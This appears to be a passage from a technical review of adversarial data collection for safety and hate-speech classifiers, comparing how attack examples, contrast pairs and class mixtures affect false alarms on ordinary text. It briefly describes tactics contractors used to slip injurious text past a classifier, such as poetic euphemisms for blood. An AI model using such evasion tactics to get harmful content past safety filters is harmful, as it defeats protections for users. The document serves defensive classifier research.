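Instructions can steer writers away from borderline examples. The German project, *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, told its annotators to write examples that were clearly hateful or clearly not. Kappa was 0.83 in the first round, when annotators wrote freely, and 0.99 for the few new examples they wrote in the second. Most of the early disagreements came from questions the guidelines didn't answer, such as whether migrants from France or the United States counted as a protected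 group and how to treat a text that quotes hate speech without comment. The researchers settled these questions and revised the first round's labels to match.

Vidgen and colleagues, by contrast, saw agreement fall. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same end points as kappa but works with more than two labellers. Alpha was 0.815 for the texts that annotators wrote from scratch in the second round, 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. From the third round on, annotators based their entries on hateful content they found online. The share of hateful entries that expressed hate only implicitly rose from 15% to 24% and then 29%, and people tend to disagree more about such texts.

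The attacks probably came closer to real hate speech as they became harder to label. A low alpha therefore does not prove that the data are far from ordinary use. Vidgen and colleagues note that an earlier dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, which nobody wrote to fool a classifier, had an alpha of only 0.45. Telling writers to avoid doubtful cases gives cleaner labels but leaves out some of the texts that will be difficult for a deployed classifier.

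### Repeated tactics and personal habits

Attack writers tend to reuse tricks that work. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of Redwood's contractors, reports that the people on its team who were best at attacking the injury classifier had a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience. Euphemisms and double negatives failed. Poetic description worked, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood, and so did saying that something had to happen to prevent an injury and then that it hadn't happened. The team then explored variations on these tactics.

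Redwood updated its classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final version of its tools, so the same simple tactics kept succeeding. dmz recommends collecting attacks in many small batches and retraining the classifier after each one, to push contractors towards new kinds of attack.

Vidgen and colleagues had a similar problem in their second round. Annotators were using templates, repeating a sentence and changing only the name of the group. They said this helped them cover many groups and exploit a weakness they had found. But a classifier learns a template easily and gains little from further copies, so the researchers banned templates. They also found that some annotators had written unrealistic entries to fit an assigned type of attack, such as hateful statements containing positive words, and changed the guidance to stress realism.

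Paying for each successful attack would give writers another reason to repeat themselves. Neither Vidgen and colleagues nor Dinan and colleagues did this. Vidgen and colleagues paid their hate speech annotators £16 an hour, and the annotators still used templates. Dinan and colleagues gave crowdworkers points that did not affect their pay, although they could receive bonuses for good effort. Neither team compared payment methods, so we can only guess how much the method matters. To increase variety, Dinan and colleagues suggested a topic, such as Gouda cheese or bowling, for half of the single-message attacks.

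Annotators' writing habits can make a classifier look better than it is when the same people write the training and test data. In their second round, Vidgen and colleagues got good results with this overlap, but performance dropped substantially when they held out some annotators' work. They then built their test sets so that about half of the entries came from annotators whose work appeared in neither the training data nor the development data used for tuning.

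Their published scores give a rough idea of the effect. A classifier trained only on second-round data had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts) of 84.4% on that round's development set, which came from annotators whose work was also in the training data. It scored 76.5% on the test set, which came from held-out writers. This gap of 7.9 points shrank to 1.4 in the third round and was 2.9 in the fourth. Banning templates may have narrowed it, but the annotators had also begun to draw on real hate speech, and the held-out writers changed from round to round.

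A project can avoid writers' habits by collecting the classifier's mistakes on existing text. For its third round, the German team ran its classifier on a million newspaper sentences, which were unlikely to be hateful, and it flagged 8,056. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, and only 48 were hate speech. The rest were false alarms on real sentences, so they contained no attacker's style for a classifier to learn. Harmful text that the classifier misses is harder to find this way, because someone would have to read a huge number of unflagged sentences to find a few hateful ones.

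### Comparing base rates and labels

Developers can measure the shift between attack examples and ordinary data before they retrain the classifier. They need a random sample of the texts it will handle, which for a guard model means messages from real users. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests for testing language models, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations.

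The base rate should come first because it is easy to compare and can differ widely, even within one project. In the German dataset, hate speech made up 46.0% of the first round, 73.6% of the second (mostly translated English attacks), 1.5% of the newspaper round and 39.4% of the fourth. The overall rate, 42.4%, does not show this variation. Kaur similarly points out that, in tests of language models, the measured rate of harm depends on how it is elicited and scored as well as on the model.

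When harmful text is rare, a sample of ordinary data must be large to be likely to include any. If 1% of texts are harmful, it takes 299 random texts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful ones below 5%. At the 0.04% rate that OpenAI found for self-harm, it takes about 7,500, and a useful estimate of the rate takes many more.

Developers also need to check that the labels mean the same thing in both sources. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a mismatch between two public datasets used to train chatbots to answer safely. Each entry pairs a "chosen" response with a "rejected" one. In one dataset, "chosen" meant only the safer of the two, and a language model judge rated 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. In the other, "rejected" meant less helpful, and the judge rated 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. Anyone who merged the datasets without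 checking would have trained on contradictory labels.

To check directly whether attack examples and ordinary data were labelled under different rules, researchers can mix a few hundred attack examples with ordinary texts, hide where each came from, and have the same people label them all under the rules for ordinary data. The share of attack examples whose label changes is an estimate of how much the rules differ. Redwood similarly hid the source of each snippet from its labellers to reduce bias.

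### The proxy A-distance

Base rates and labels don't show how different the texts themselves are. For that, developers can do what Ben-David and colleagues did with product reviews and train a second classifier to guess which source a text came from. This source classifier never sees the harm labels. With equal numbers of texts from each source, its error rate on held-out texts gives the proxy A-distance:

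distance = 2(1 − 2 × error)

The distance is 0 if the source classifier does no better than guessing, which gives an error of 0.5, and 2 if it never makes a mistake. Let a be the share of attack examples that the source classifier calls attacks, and b the share of ordinary texts that it calls attacks. Its error is then (1 − a + b)/2, so 1 − 2 × error equals a − b. The distance is therefore twice the difference between the two shares, or 2(a − b).

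Suppose a developer has 2,000 texts from each source, trains the source classifier on 1,500 of each and tests it on the remaining 1,000. If it gets 80 of them wrong, the error is 0.08 and the distance is 2(1 − 0.16) = 1.68. Sampling error on the 1,000 test texts gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.61 to 1.75.

In the offensive messages from Dinan and colleagues, profanity was seven times as common in the control arm as in first-round attacks, but it separates the two groups poorly because most messages in both contain none. A rule that called every message without profanity an attack would be wrong about 2.6% of the attacks and 81.8% of the control-arm messages. Its average error would be 42.2%, which gives a distance of only 0.31. A source classifier that uses whole messages can combine many such differences and will usually give a larger distance.

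A difference in base rates can also produce a large distance by itself. In the injury data, 62% of the tool-assisted training attacks and 2.4% of ordinary snippets are injurious. A source classifier that only detected injuries, but did so perfectly, would reach a distance of 2(0.62 − 0.024) = 1.19, even if the injurious texts in both sources were identical. It is more informative to compare harmful attacks with harmful ordinary texts, and harmless attacks with harmless ordinary texts, but this takes a lot of labeling when harm is rare. At a base rate of 2.4%, a developer would have to label about 42,000 ordinary texts to find 1,000 harmful ones.

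The source classifier should be of the same type as the safety classifier, so that it picks up only differences the safety classifier could also detect. It should be tested on texts by writers whose work it hasn't seen, and paraphrases or edited versions of a text should go in the same split as the original. Otherwise, it may score well by memorizing individual writers or texts.

Distances between samples of ordinary data help interpret the distance to attack examples. Two random samples from the same month should have a distance close to 0, and a clearly higher value suggests a fault in the procedure. Kumar and colleagues include a same-source reference of this kind when they compare their training and test prompts. Samples from different months show how much ordinary data change without any attack. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026)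 studies such changes by dividing real chatbot prompts from WildChat by date, user group and region, and builds 192 pairings of training data with differently distributed test data. A distance of 1.68 between attack examples and this month's traffic is less worrying than it may seem if last year's traffic is at least as far away.

Whether the attack examples harm performance on ordinary data depends on how far they lie from that data, whether the labels in the two sources conflict, and whether one classifier can fit both.

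### When the classifier learns to recognize attacks

If a source classifier can tell attack examples from ordinary texts, a safety classifier probably can too, and training may encourage it to. In the injury data, the odds of injury are 0.10/0.90 in the initial training snippets and 0.62/0.38 in the tool-assisted attacks, about 15 times higher. Going by those shares alone, a text that would otherwise score 0.05 should score 0.44 once the classifier detects the marks of a tool-assisted attack. These might be an odd replacement word, a favourite plot device or an ornate way of describing blood. The classifier can reduce its training loss this way without getting better at identifying injuries.

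dmz suspects that this explains much of the apparent gain in robustness at Redwood. The classifier may have picked up "telltale signs" of the contractors' attacks and become wary of those texts only. It would then do well on new attacks from the same people using the same tools, and fail when someone with a different style tried.

The effect on ordinary data depends on how common the marks are there. If they are rare, performance will hold steady, but only because what the classifier has learned seldom applies to ordinary texts. If they are common, as "not" is in polite conversation, false alarms will rise.

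Developers can test for this by editing the harm out of some attack examples but keeping the style. If the scores stay high, the classifier is reacting to the style. They can also recruit new attackers who haven't seen the earlier attacks, and compare how often the classifier misses harm in their texts with how often it does so in new texts from the original group.

Frequent retraining may also help. Once a classifier flags texts with a recognizable mark, those texts no longer count as successful attacks, and writers have to produce something closer to ordinary text. Measuring the proxy A-distance within the harmful class after each round would show whether this is happening. If the distance isn't shrinking, the writers are probably still finding new attacks that look unlike anything in ordinary use.

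## Choosing attack examples of one class or of both

Attackers can look for harmful texts that a classifier lets through, or for harmless texts that it flags. Developers who worry mainly about missed harm may ask only for harmful texts. Retraining then adds a new kind of harmful text but no harmless text that resembles it, so the classifier may start to flag ordinary texts with similar wording. Asking for both kinds should reduce that risk. Projects using the two approaches have had very different results on harmless text, but they also differed in many other ways.

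### Three rounds of offensive messages

Dinan and colleagues collected only offensive attacks. By the end of the third round, their training data contained 2,400 attack messages and 21,600 safe chat utterances, on top of 114,656 Wikipedia comments. The control arm had the same number of new texts, but its writers had no classifier to beat. All the classifiers were evaluated on the same Wikipedia test comments.

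| Classifier | F1 | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 1,000 offensive comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | 85.3% | 81.5% | 141 |
| Control arm, 1,000 messages | 80.6% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 185 |
| Control arm, 2,000 messages | 81.1% | 78.4% | 84.1% | 232 |
| Control arm, 3,000 messages | 82.1% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 178 |
| Attack round 1 | 81.3% | 78.6% | 84.3% | 230 |
| Attack round 2 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 85.4% | 311 |
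| Attack round 3 | 78.0% | 71.4% | 86.1% | 346 |

The last column follows from precision P and recall R. On a test set with H offensive comments, a classifier catches RH of them and flags RH/P comments in total, so it raises RH(1/P − 1) false alarms. The original classifier raised 0.8153 × (1/0.8529 − 1) = 0.141 false alarms per offensive comment. After three rounds of attacks, the retrained classifier raised 0.346, about 2.5 times as many. Roughly a tenth of the test comments are offensive, so the false positive rate rose from about 1.5% to about 3.6%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the retrained classifier caught 45 more than the original and raised 205 more false alarms.

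Some of this would have happened with any new data. The control arm lost 1.3 points of F1 after 3,000 messages and the attack-trained classifier lost 5.4, so about 4 points of the loss are associated with the attacks. A stricter labelling rule can't explain the gap, because the control arm's writers worked under the same definition of "offensive". The base rate can't explain it either, because the control data had the same nine safe utterances for each offensive one. However, the control arm's own false alarms went from 185 to 232 and back to 178, and the researchers give no spread across training runs for these scores. A difference of 50 false alarms could easily be noise, though a difference of 168 is less likely to be.

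The cut-off is a more serious complication, because the researchers tuned it for each classifier on that classifier's own kind of new data. A classifier needs a low cut-off to catch attack messages but can use a higher one for plainly offensive messages.

The results on chat data fit this explanation. Dinan and colleagues also tested on 300 plainly offensive messages and 2,700 safe chat utterances, and each classifier's precision and recall give the number of texts it flagged. The original caught 174 of the offensive messages and wrongly flagged 37 safe utterances. The classifier trained with 3,000 added control messages caught 256 and wrongly flagged 26, and the one trained with three rounds of attacks caught 275 and wrongly flagged 82. The attack-trained classifier flagged all three kinds of text more often: Wikipedia comments, plain insults and small talk. A lower threshold would have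 that effect, but so could a classifier that is worse at ranking offensive texts above safe ones.

Separating the two requires a comparison at equal recall, and the table allows only one. One round of attacks and two rounds of control messages both gave a recall of about 84%, with 230 and 232 false alarms respectively. At that level, attack data did no more damage than plain data and took half as many new messages. No pair of rows allows the same check after the third round, so some of the final gap may come from the choice of cut-off, which an operator could have changed.

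A chatbot developer would probably care more about the small talk than the Wikipedia comments. On safe chat, the attack-trained classifier had a false positive rate of 3.0%, compared with 1.0% for the control arm. But it caught 195 of 300 held-out attack messages, while the control arm caught 86.

### Why safe padding gives little protection

The safe utterances that accompanied the attacks came from conversations between two strangers getting to know each other by discussing their interests. Including them kept attacks at a tenth of the examples, but they were not selected for their resemblance to the attacks.

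The invented single-word classifier described earlier shows why that matters. Adding 150 attacks that used "snake" as an insult raised the word's score from 0.01 to 0.60. If developers then added 1,350 safe remarks about bowling, nine for each attack, the score would stay at 0.60 because none of the remarks contains "snake". If they instead added 150 harmless texts about snakes, the score would fall to 151/400, or 0.38, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

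A real classifier uses more than single words, but the same thing can happen with negation, sarcasm or figures of speech. If these are common in the attacks and rare in the padding, a classifier may learn to treat them as signs of offence. It could then flag harmless comments by Wikipedia editors, who presumably use plenty of negation when they argue about an article.

Hostile conversations also contain harmless text suitable for training a classifier, so nobody has to request it separately. When Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke a chatbot, the workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. About 60% of the nearly 79,000 utterances were safe, and they came from the same exchanges as the offensive ones. The researchers trained classifiers on these conversations, using F1 on unsafe validation messages to decide when to stop training.

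They report that a chatbot screened by such a classifier did better than one screened by existing safety classifiers, and that their new methods kept the chatbot about as engaging as the best available chatbots. This is mildly reassuring, since frequent false alarms would spoil a conversation. But engagingness depends on many things besides the classifier, and a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 3% might not noticeably change it.

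### Attacking in both directions

Vidgen and colleagues asked annotators to write both hateful and harmless texts that would fool their classifier. They had trained the original classifier on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets, 22% of which were hateful or toxic. In the first round, annotators fooled it with 49.2% of their hateful entries and 64.6% of their harmless ones. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but only this assignment gives the overall rate of 54.7%.) The classifier was therefore easier to fool into flagging harmless text than into missing hate, which a project that collected only hateful attacks would not have discovered.

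In the first round, 65% of entries were hateful and there were no contrast pairs. From the second round on, the researchers balanced the classes, and edits that completed contrast pairs made up half of each round. Annotators might change the target, turn an insult into praise, negate a hostile claim or attribute it to someone the writer condemns. They made these edits without seeing the classifier's output, so the edited half of a contrast pair doesn't necessarily fool the classifier.

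In the second round, the researchers also gave annotators a list of 12 kinds of harmless text that classifiers tend to flag. The list included swearing for emphasis, abuse directed at a sofa or a car, criticism of capitalism, and "black" as the colour of a cat.

Vidgen and colleagues checked for particular weaknesses using HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test texts by Röttger and colleagues. It covers 18 ways of expressing hate and 11 kinds of harmless text that look similar, such as a sentence that quotes a slur to object to it. About 69% of the texts are hateful. The original classifier labeled 60% of the texts correctly.

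Adding the first round's data produced a classifier that correctly labeled 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower score on harmless texts than the original classifier's. After two more rounds, both with balanced classes and contrast pairs, the figures rose to 95% and 93%. Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored 90% on the hateful texts and 48% on the harmless ones.

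The dip in the middle looks like a small version of what happened to the offensive-message detector. The change in base rate explains little of it. Even with the first-round entries repeated in training, the share of hateful texts rose only from 22% to about 26%, which would raise every log-odds by 0.2. More likely, the new hateful entries raised the scores of harmless texts with similar wording, and the later rounds supplied the missing harmless examples.

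The recovery may be partly due to the choice of HateCheck as the test. Annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses that includes many of those HateCheck tests. After removing capitals and punctuation, Vidgen and colleagues found only 21 matches between the two sets of texts, or 0.05% of their dataset, but a classifier can benefit from training on similar examples without having seen the exact wording. HateCheck's texts are also short and simple. The researchers treat a high score as evidence that certain weaknesses are absent, not as proof that the classifier works well in general.

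On their third-round test set, which is closer to real hate speech, adding repeated copies of the first round's data lowered macro F1 from 66.1% to 62.9%. The presence of this attack data alone doesn't explain the drop, because macro F1 rose slightly, to 67.2%, when the researchers included the first-round entries without repeating them. On the third round's development set, the classifier trained on repeated entries also improved, from 58.2% to 66.5%.

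The third-round set differs from ordinary data because half of its entries are hateful and half are contrast pair edits. The project's main tests were the four rounds' own test sets and HateCheck, none of which came from the 11 public datasets that the first classifier learned from. The final classifier could therefore have lost several points on those datasets without the loss appearing in these results.

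### Hate written with emoji

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *HATEMOJI*, continued from the fourth round with three more, in which annotators had to include at least one emoji, for example by using it to replace a threatening verb or the name of a group. The resulting 5,912 entries are half hateful and half harmless, and every original has a partner with the opposite label. To create the partner, annotators could keep the words and swap the emoji, or keep the emoji and make a small change to the words.

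The starting classifier had an F1 of 49.0% on the emoji test sets. One round of retraining raised this to 76.9%, and two more rounds added nothing. Over the same three rounds, F1 on the earlier text-only test sets fell from 84.7% to 84.4% and accuracy from 82.8% to 82.7%. Sampling error on those 4,119 texts is about 0.6 points of accuracy, so the classifier apparently learned about emoji without getting worse on plain text.

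Two features of the design make this result less impressive. The text-only sets are Vidgen and colleagues' attack data, so the result shows only that training on new attacks didn't make the classifier worse on old ones. Kirk and colleagues also used those same test sets to choose between candidate classifiers. Their selection rule gave equal weight to accuracy on all earlier rounds and accuracy on the newest, so a candidate that had become much worse on plain text was unlikely to be chosen. This is a sensible way to build a classifier, and other developers could do the same with separate validation data, but it means the reported stability is partly a result of the selection.

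Their own test suite, HatemojiCheck, provides more direct evidence about ordinary text. Overall accuracy on its harmless texts changed little, from 79.9% with the starting classifier to 82.0% after the third round of retraining. But one group of tests contains neutral statements about someone's identity, without emoji, like "My new manager is a woman". The classifiers from the first two rounds labeled only 45% and 43% of these correctly and called the rest hateful, even though the training data by then held thousands of contrast pairs from both projects.

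### The same classifier with different mixtures

The German project, *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, is unusual because it tested its retrained classifiers on the original sources, tweets and newspaper comments. The researchers added the attack data one round at a time and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Over the four rounds, macro F1 rose by 18 to 20 points on the project's own attack data and on the German version of HateCheck. On the original sources, it fell slightly after they added the second round's data. The researchers show this drop in a graph but don't report its size.

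The project's four rounds of attack data added 7,701 texts to an initial training set of only 5,158. Given how much was added, it is encouraging that performance on the original sources dropped only slightly. It may also matter that the drop came with the second round, whose texts were mostly hateful.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the class mixture. The researchers added 800 examples from each round to the original training data, one round at a time, and compared the resulting classifiers on each type of HateCheck text. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a few of these types.

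| German HateCheck texts | Accuracy before | Round 1 (46% hateful) | Round 2 (74%) | Round 3 (1.5%) | Round 4 (39%) | All rounds mixed (42%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: neutral mention of a protected group | 35.7% | +46.4 | −31.4 | +45.0 | +57.9 | +55.0 |
| Harmless: hateful statement with a negation | 24.3% | +30.7 | −22.9 | +38.6 | +55.0 | +55.0 |
| Hateful: implicit insult | 74.5% | −3.4 | +23.4 | −31.0 | −30.3 | +3.4 |
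| Hateful: direct threat | 93.6% | −7.9 | +5.7 | −27.1 | −37.9 | −7.1 |
| Whole suite | 76.8% | +2.8 | +1.2 | −2.1 | +1.3 | +9.8 |

The starting classifier already flagged most neutral mentions of a protected group. Training on 800 examples from the mostly hateful second round reduced its accuracy on these mentions to about 4%. Training on the same number of newspaper sentences, nearly all harmless, more than doubled that accuracy, but the classifier then missed many more threats and implicit insults. Collecting only false alarms is therefore no safer than collecting only missed harm, because either one shifts errors to the other class. Mixing the rounds kept most of the gain on harmless texts, lowered accuracy on hateful ones only slightly, and gave the best overall result by a wide margin.

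The share of hateful texts doesn't explain everything, though, and contrast pairs also seem able to skew a classifier. Accuracy on direct threats fell by 38 points after the fourth round, which consisted mainly of contrast pair edits. That round was 39% hateful, slightly more than the third or so in the original sources, so the base rate alone should have made the classifier a little quicker to flag texts. The annotators had edited texts that the classifier got wrong or was unsure about, and the harmless versions may have taught it that threatening words are often innocent.

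### When contrast pairs raise false alarms

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, suspected that contrast pairs might cause false positives by teaching a classifier to rely too heavily on words that name a group. If an annotator makes a hateful sentence about Muslims harmless by changing its target to the local council, only the group's name differs between the two versions. A classifier trained on many such pairs could learn that the name itself decides the label, and then flag anyone who mentions being Muslim.

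For hate speech, they used the entries and contrast pairs from Vidgen and colleagues. For sexism, they used a collection by Samory and colleagues, in which annotators had edited sexist texts into harmless ones but not the reverse. For each subject, they trained one set of classifiers on original texts alone and another on a mixture of original and edited texts. Edited texts made up half of the hate speech mixture and a quarter of the sexism mixture. These edited texts replaced originals, so the second set of classifiers was trained on fewer originals.

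Sen and colleagues ran the comparison with BERT, a language model that developers often adapt into classifiers, and with logistic regression on word counts. Their tests included HateCheck and texts that mention a group, which were either tweets from other datasets or held-out texts from the original collections. Each cell gives BERT's error rates, starting with the rate for original texts alone.

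| Subject and test | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets from other datasets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Hate speech, original collection | 0% → 10% | 2% → 6% |
| Sexism, tweets from other datasets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck texts about women | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Sexism, original collection | 21% → 41% | 17% → 9% |

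Contrast pairs raised the false positive rate in five of the six comparisons. They also raised it for the logistic regression classifiers on every test, including from 12% to 31% on tweets about protected groups. Macro F1 on text from other sources still rose in every case, because the classifiers also missed fewer harmful examples. On the original collections, BERT's macro F1 fell from 99% to 92% on hate speech and from 81% to 76% on sexism.

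In most of the rows, false positives rise while false negatives fall, and as with the Wikipedia comments, the threshold could partly explain this. It can't explain two rows in which both error rates moved in the same direction. Both fell with HateCheck, so the hate speech classifier had become better at telling the classes apart, and both rose on the original hate speech collection, so it had become worse. But the original collection's test has only 40 harmless texts, so a 10% false positive rate means four mistakes. The sexism result is more reliable because it rests on 385 harmless texts, although some of the loss may come from having fewer original texts to learn from.

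The sexism experiment also complicates the advice to add harmless examples. All the edited texts were harmless, but false alarms still roughly doubled on the original collection. Harmless examples reduce false alarms only on the features they keep, and removing sexism from a sentence often means removing or changing a gendered word. The remaining gendered words are then more strongly associated with sexism than before. Sexist texts also made up half of the new mixture, compared with 44% of the originals, but that change is too small to double the false alarm rate.

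Sen and colleagues tested this explanation by separating edits to the defining words, such as the name of a group, from other edits, such as inserting a negation. They trained classifiers on data in which a fifth of the texts were edits of one type or an even mixture of the two. On the original sexism collection, BERT's false positive rate was 29% with edits to defining words, 27% with other edits and 25% with the mixture, compared with 21% with no edits. On the hate speech collection, the rates were 8%, 0% and 2%, in the same order. The differences are modest, but edits to defining words gave the highest rate on both collections.

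The hate speech data, the one exception in the table, supports the same explanation. There, 55% of the edits changed words that express feeling, turning hostility into affection while keeping the group's name. Such pairs teach a classifier to rely on the attitude expressed. The classifier trained only on the original texts wrongly flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", but BERT trained on the pairs did not.

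### How much the choice of class explains

These projects provide only weak evidence that attacks of both classes reduce performance on ordinary data less than attacks of one class, mainly because their tests are so different. The reported loss was five points of F1 with attacks of one class and almost nothing with attacks of both. Dinan and colleagues measured their loss on the benchmark their classifier started from. Vidgen and colleagues didn't run that test, and Kirk and colleagues used old attack data. Of the projects that collected attacks of both classes, only the German one tested on its original sources, and it also found a slight loss.

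The projects also used different amounts of attack data, but this difference would not favour the two-sided projects. Dinan and colleagues added 2,400 attack messages to a training set of more than 114,000 comments. The German researchers added one and a half times as much attack data as they had ordinary data, and still saw only a slight loss. If the amount of attack data were the main cause of harm, their classifier should have suffered more. But the German classifier was a larger and newer language model, its annotators had been trained, and nobody tuned its cut-off on attack data alone. Any of these could account for some of the difference.

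Comparisons within a single project are better evidence, because far more stays the same. In the German experiment with 800 examples per round, changing the composition of the added data changed accuracy on neutral sentences by almost 90 points, with the same starting data and model. The second classifier from Vidgen and colleagues also got worse on harmless texts after a mostly hateful round, and it recovered after balanced ones. Both results come from HateCheck, whose texts are much harder than most posts, so the effect on ordinary data is probably much smaller. It is likely to go in the same direction, though, because ordinary posts also mention religions, nationalities and sexual orientation.

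Two-sided collection is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the gap between the projects, perhaps a large part, but these experiments don't show how much. None of the projects ran a direct test, which would add equal numbers of attack examples to two copies of one classifier's training data. All the attacks in one copy would be harmful, and half of those in the other would be harmless, with ordinary texts added to keep the base rates equal. The researchers would then train the classifier on each copy and compare false alarms on ordinary data at equal recall.

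Developers can already start collecting harmless attacks, which expose mistakes that harmful ones can't. The results suggest choosing these harmless texts carefully. Adding small talk about hobbies restores the base rate, but the wording of the attacks remains correlated with harm in the training data. Contrast pairs work best when many of them keep the name of the group and change what the writer says about it. Developers should also include plain, friendly or neutral sentences that mention people's identities, because classifiers trained on thousands of contrast pairs still flagged more than half of such sentences.

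## Deciding how much attack data to add

Developers have to decide how many attack examples to put into the training data and what to mix them with. Safety-classifier projects offer little guidance, because they have rarely changed the amount of attack data without also changing its kind. When Dinan and colleagues went from one round to three, they added more attack messages, but the later messages also targeted stronger classifiers. The best-controlled experiments come from question answering and natural language inference. These tasks have no rare class to detect and no threshold, so experiments on them can measure whether attack data damage what a model has learned, but not how many false alarms a safety classifier would raise.

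### Adding, replacing or training on attacks alone

Suppose a developer has N ordinary texts and a smaller number, M, of attack examples. The developer can test the effect of the attack examples in three ways.

| Design | Ordinary texts | Attack examples | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | N | M | Given that the developer already has the attacks, does including them help or harm? |
| Replacing | N − M | M | If the developer can only afford N labels, should some of them go to attacks? |
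| Attacks alone | 0 | M | How well can attack examples stand in for ordinary texts? |

The same attack examples can look harmless in one experimental design and damaging in another. A model trained only on attacks may do badly on ordinary data because it has never seen most kinds of ordinary text. When attacks replace some of the ordinary texts, a drop in performance on ordinary data could come from the attacks or from the missing texts. Most projects add attacks to their ordinary data, but the injury experiment at Redwood Research replaced ordinary snippets with attacks to keep the total number of snippets fixed.

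### A randomised comparison in question answering

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues had crowdworkers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, write five questions about it and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned workers to fool BERT, fool another language model called ELECTRA, or write questions with no model to fool. Everyone received 75 cents per passage, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong. In total, 741 people wrote questions.

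The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the BERT attackers wrote, including those that failed to fool it. The third contained questions from the workers who had no model to fool. For each passage, all three sets had the same number of questions.

They trained models on these sets, with and without the original training data, 23,100 questions from a version of the public dataset Natural Questions. The table gives F1 on the original validation questions. In question answering, F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

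| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 23,100 questions | 80.5 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| Original + successful attacks | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| Original + random sample of attempts | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Original + questions written without a model | 79.8 | 80.4 | 81.2 |
| Original, 11,300 questions | 74.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 |
| Successful attacks alone | 47.9 | 55.1 | 56.6 |
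| Random sample of attempts alone | 60.6 | 64.9 | 67.5 |
| Questions written without a model alone | 62.3 | 62.8 | 69.5 |

Adding successful attacks lowered scores on this benchmark by 0.5 to 0.7 points, even though they made up a third of the training data. For BERT, adding questions written without a model lowered the score by exactly the same amount. For the other two models, the differences between the effects of the two kinds of questions were about the size of the variation between training runs, so there is little sign that the attacks themselves lowered scores.

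BERT scored 26 points lower when trained only on successful attacks than when trained on the same number of original questions. About 12 of those points come from switching to a new source of questions, since training on new questions written without a model lowered the score by about that much. The other 14 or so come from using successful attacks.

Most of those 14 points seem to come from discarding the failed attempts. When trained on a random sample of all attempts, BERT scored only 1.7 points lower than when trained on questions written without a model, and RoBERTa scored 2.1 points higher. Differences in question type help explain this. Of 1,130 validation questions from each source, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of the random attempts and 50 of the successful attacks. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so a training set made up of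 questions that fooled it contained few about dates. Successful attacks may also include more labelling errors, because a model's correct answer is counted as a mistake if the marked answer is wrong.

A safety team that keeps only successful attacks would lose easy cases in the same way. Keeping the failed attacks would take little extra work, since someone has already written them.

### Stable on one benchmark, worse on others

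Kaushik and colleagues also tested their models on 12 other public question-answering datasets, where the choice of added data mattered more. Averaging their F1 scores for RoBERTa across these datasets gives 59.1 with the original training data alone, 55.8 after adding successful attacks, 60.3 after adding a random sample of attempts, and 61.4 after adding questions written without a model. The largest losses from successful attacks were on SearchQA (from 49.3 to 35.3) and TriviaQA (from 59.6 to 48.6).

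The original benchmark can miss side effects. RoBERTa's score on it fell by only half a point, but the model became much worse on other questions that weren't written to fool BERT.

The results for BERT were more favourable. It was initially very weak on the other datasets, and adding successful attacks improved its F1 on ten of the 12. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia, its F1 rose from 46.0 to 66.3. However, adding the same number of questions written without a model did at least as well on every dataset, and raised F1 on SQuAD to 73.2.

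Models trained on attack data did do better on other attacks. Kaushik and colleagues tested RoBERTa on three sets of attacks from *Beat the AI* (2020), a reading-comprehension project. RoBERTa trained only on successful attacks gave exactly the right answer 6 to 9 percentage points more often than RoBERTa trained only on questions written without a model to attack. They note that *Beat the AI* found that trends varied with which model the workers attacked and which model the researchers then trained.

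### Replacing part of a large training set

In natural language inference, a model usually labels a sentence as following from a passage, contradicting it or doing neither. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write sentences meant to make a model choose the wrong label, and collected 162,865 training examples over three rounds. Their ordinary data were SNLI and MNLI, two public datasets that together have about 943,000 training examples. They tried all three designs with RoBERTa.

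| Design | Training data | SNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Ordinary data only | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| Adding | Ordinary data + attack data | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Replacing | Ordinary data only | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Replacing | Same total, with attack data replacing part | 93.3% | 90.8% |
| Attacks alone | Attack data only | 83.5% | 86.3% |

(The second row also includes a fact-checking dataset, and the replacement rows use SNLI's development set instead of its test set.)

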